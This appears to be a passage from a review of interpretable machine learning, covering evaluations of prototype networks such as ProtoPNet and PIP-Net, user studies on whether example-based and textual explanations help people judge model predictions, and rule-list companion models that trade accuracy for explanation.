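### Do prototypes stand for one thing?

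People who read a prototype network's explanation will probably assume that each prototype stands for something definite, such as a red crown. Schlinge and colleagues tested this for three networks: ProtoPNet, PIP-Net, and ProtoPool, which lets several classes share a prototype. They used 22 measures grouped under five properties:

- **Completeness:** whether the highlighted part of the picture contains everything the match depends on. They added noise outside the highlighted area and recorded how much the match changed.
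- **Continuity:** whether a prototype still responds in the same way after slight changes in brightness, blur or image compression.
- **Contrast:** whether different prototypes respond to different things.
- **Complexity:** whether a prototype responds to the object or the background, and whether it keeps to the same annotated part, such as the beak, from one picture to the next.
- **Compactness:** how many prototypes the model uses.

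The compactness results for birds show how much there is to read:

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes active per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

ProtoPNet's explanations show a few strong prototype matches, such as a woodpecker's head and wing, but more than a thousand weaker ones can also add to the total score. A prototype counts as active if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest for that photograph.

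PIP-Net was the most accurate network on all four datasets and also did best on most measures of explanation quality, so there was no trade-off between accuracy and good explanations here. But none of the networks did well at keeping a prototype to one part of the bird, and PIP-Net was only slightly better than the others. A prototype might match a beak in one photograph and a wing in the next. Each picture looks convincing by itself, so people can see the problem only by comparing many of them.

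ProtoPNet's developers proposed a pruning step to remove background prototypes. When Schlinge and colleagues tested it, it deleted about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes and lowered average accuracy by about a point, but the remaining prototypes overlapped the background almost as much as before.

These measures also have weaknesses. They cover only the five most active prototypes for each photograph, and several depend on the method that draws the highlighted area. PIP-Net's developers had reported much purer prototypes, but they checked only the ten closest training images for each prototype. Schlinge and colleagues did not include a black-box model, so they could not measure an accuracy gap.

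The evaluation covers images only. For models that combine several modalities, developers have mostly measured whether prototypes separate the classes cleanly. CAMP's full training, for example, reduced prototype impurity (how far a prototype mixes cases from different classes) from 0.22 to 0.04. But a prototype with low impurity can still represent nothing that a doctor would recognise.

In *PIPNet3D* (2024), which detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, two radiologists inspected each prototype. They judged most of them to be coherent, but one prototype for healthy brains showed enlarged ventricles, which both recognised as a sign of the disease. Switching off the prototypes without a coherent pattern did not significantly change performance. This is encouraging, but failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. Among versions of this design, the more accurate models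 also tended to show more prototypes per scan (a correlation of 0.91), which made their explanations longer.

### Do examples help people catch mistakes?

An explanation that is faithful to the model can still fail to help its reader. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 English speakers to judge a classifier of handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. Each person saw 36 digits, half of them misclassified, with the model's prediction and three training examples of the predicted digit. One group saw the examples most similar to the new digit, while the other saw examples typical of the predicted class in the regions that matter most for recognising that class.

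Participants saw either the nearest training examples or typical ones, and rated how correct each prediction was from 1 to 5. Both groups rated correct predictions about 4.3. People who saw the nearest examples rated wrong predictions 2.83, compared with 2.49 for those who saw typical ones. The nearest examples probably made mistakes look more plausible. If the model mistakes an odd 4 for another digit, the most similar training images of that digit will be odd in the same way, while typical images make the mismatch obvious.

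Ford and Keane's result is awkward for example-based classifiers. When a classifier predicts by a vote of the nearest cases, a faithful explanation has to show those cases, but the more helpful examples in the study played no part in the prediction. A system could show both kinds of example and label them. The study had no group without examples, so it doesn't establish that showing nearest neighbours is better than showing no examples.

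People may also prefer a case close to their own even when it is hypothetical. Participants in *Comparables XAI* (2026) would consider such a case over a more distant real one, but they trusted it somewhat less. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people estimated a value with a model's help and saw either no explanation, the importance of each feature, a single altered case with a different prediction, or a range of such cases. Only the range significantly improved both their understanding of the model and the trust they showed in it.

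More trust is an improvement only if it depends on whether the model is right. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews studies in which examples and rules often made people rely more on a model, even when it was wrong. Written explanations can do the same. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) counted how often people dropped their own first answer for a different one that an AI suggested:

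| People and explanation | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, text | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| AI experience, text | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Text explanations persuaded inexperienced people almost equally well whether the suggestion was right or wrong. With bar charts, experienced people followed wrong suggestions more often than right ones. A moderator who reads a fluent paragraph about a meme may also accept a wrong label, particularly because the paragraph may not reflect how the model chose it.

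Wu and colleagues' study of eye doctors is closer to real use, since the doctors worked with three kinds of scan. According to the abstract, the concept model raised junior doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 42%, but that figure is the relative increase in their F1 score, from 38.5% to 54.7%. Their accuracy rose by 13.6 percentage points, or 26% in relative terms. The doctors also made their assisted diagnoses after their unassisted ones, so a second look at the scans may have contributed to the improvement.

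### How much accuracy would people give up?

Any non-inferiority margin depends on how much accuracy people are willing to lose, which Pan, Wang and Hara (2020) tried to measure in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*. They recruited 154 people and excluded ten who failed the control questions. Each person answered 12 questions about predictions of income, credit risk or reoffending. In each question, they chose between a short rule and a black box, given the estimated accuracy of both.

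About 80% of participants accepted the rule when it was up to 4% less accurate than the black box. At a loss of 5%, roughly another 20% of participants gave it up. Even at a loss of 25%, at least 30% still preferred the rule.

These losses are relative to the black box's accuracy. xDNN's 5.3-point loss on misogynous memes is a relative loss of 7.6%, which would put off many of these participants. The concept bottleneck for news lost 0.8%, which most would accept, and the one for birds lost 13%. Relative losses can mislead, however, because their effect on errors depends on the starting accuracy. A 4% loss takes a classifier from 99% to 95% accuracy and multiplies its errors by five, but it takes a classifier at 60% to 57.6% and raises its error rate only from 40% to 42.4%.

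The participants had an average age of 28, and most were students of computer science or business. They faced no consequences if the rule was wrong. A patient might accept a much smaller loss of accuracy, or might care more about being able to challenge the decision. The rules were also short statements about columns in a table, which are easier to understand than three memes or ten prototypes, so people might give up less accuracy to get memes or prototypes as explanations.

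### Choosing case by case

Because preferences differed so much, Pan and colleagues argue that the person using a prediction should choose the model for each case. Their companion model pairs an existing black box with an ordered list of if-then rules. The first rule that fits a case gives a prediction, and the user can accept it or use the black box's instead. The system Ghosh and colleagues built for birds also divides cases between rules and an unexplained network, but its developers fix the division during training.

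One companion model predicts juvenile delinquency from a survey. Its first rule covers 83.7% of the children and is exactly as accurate on them as the black box, at 93.3%. Later rules cover fewer children and lose more. Multiplying each rule's loss by its share of the children gives the overall cost:

| Rules the user accepts | Children with an explained prediction | Overall loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
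| First only | 83.7% | 0 points |
| First two | 90.3% | 0.2 points |
| First three | 97.1% | 0.6 points |
| All four | 99.7% | 1.1 points |

Training looks for the list with the best accuracy over all such choices. If $t$ is the share of cases that the rules decide and $A(t)$ is the resulting accuracy of the whole system, the algorithm tries to maximise

$$\int_0^1 A(t)\,dt$$

minus a penalty for each rule. It starts with three rules and repeatedly adds, removes, swaps or replaces one at random, mostly keeping the changes that help. With a random forest as the black box, this beat two existing rule-list methods on seven of eight tabular datasets, by 0.4 to 1.1 points over the better of the two. Pan and colleagues had tuned those rivals on the test data, which should have favoured the rivals.

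A user's choice depends on how reliable the displayed accuracies are. The fourth rule in the delinquency model has an accuracy of 52.4%, against 71.4% for the black box, but it covers only 2.6% of the children. That is about 21 children in a test set of a fifth of the data, and the two percentages match 11 and 15 correct answers out of 21. The 19-point difference may therefore reflect only four children.

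Pan and colleagues leave images, sound and text for future work, but some multimodal classifiers already contain the necessary parts. RA-HMD, for example, can label a meme by a neighbour vote or by a logistic head on the same embedding. When both give the same label, a moderator who takes the vote gets an explained decision without losing accuracy. When they disagree, the moderator has a reason to look more closely. People who see both labels may pick the one they already favoured. A platform could avoid this by asking moderators to choose the type of prediction before showing them either label.
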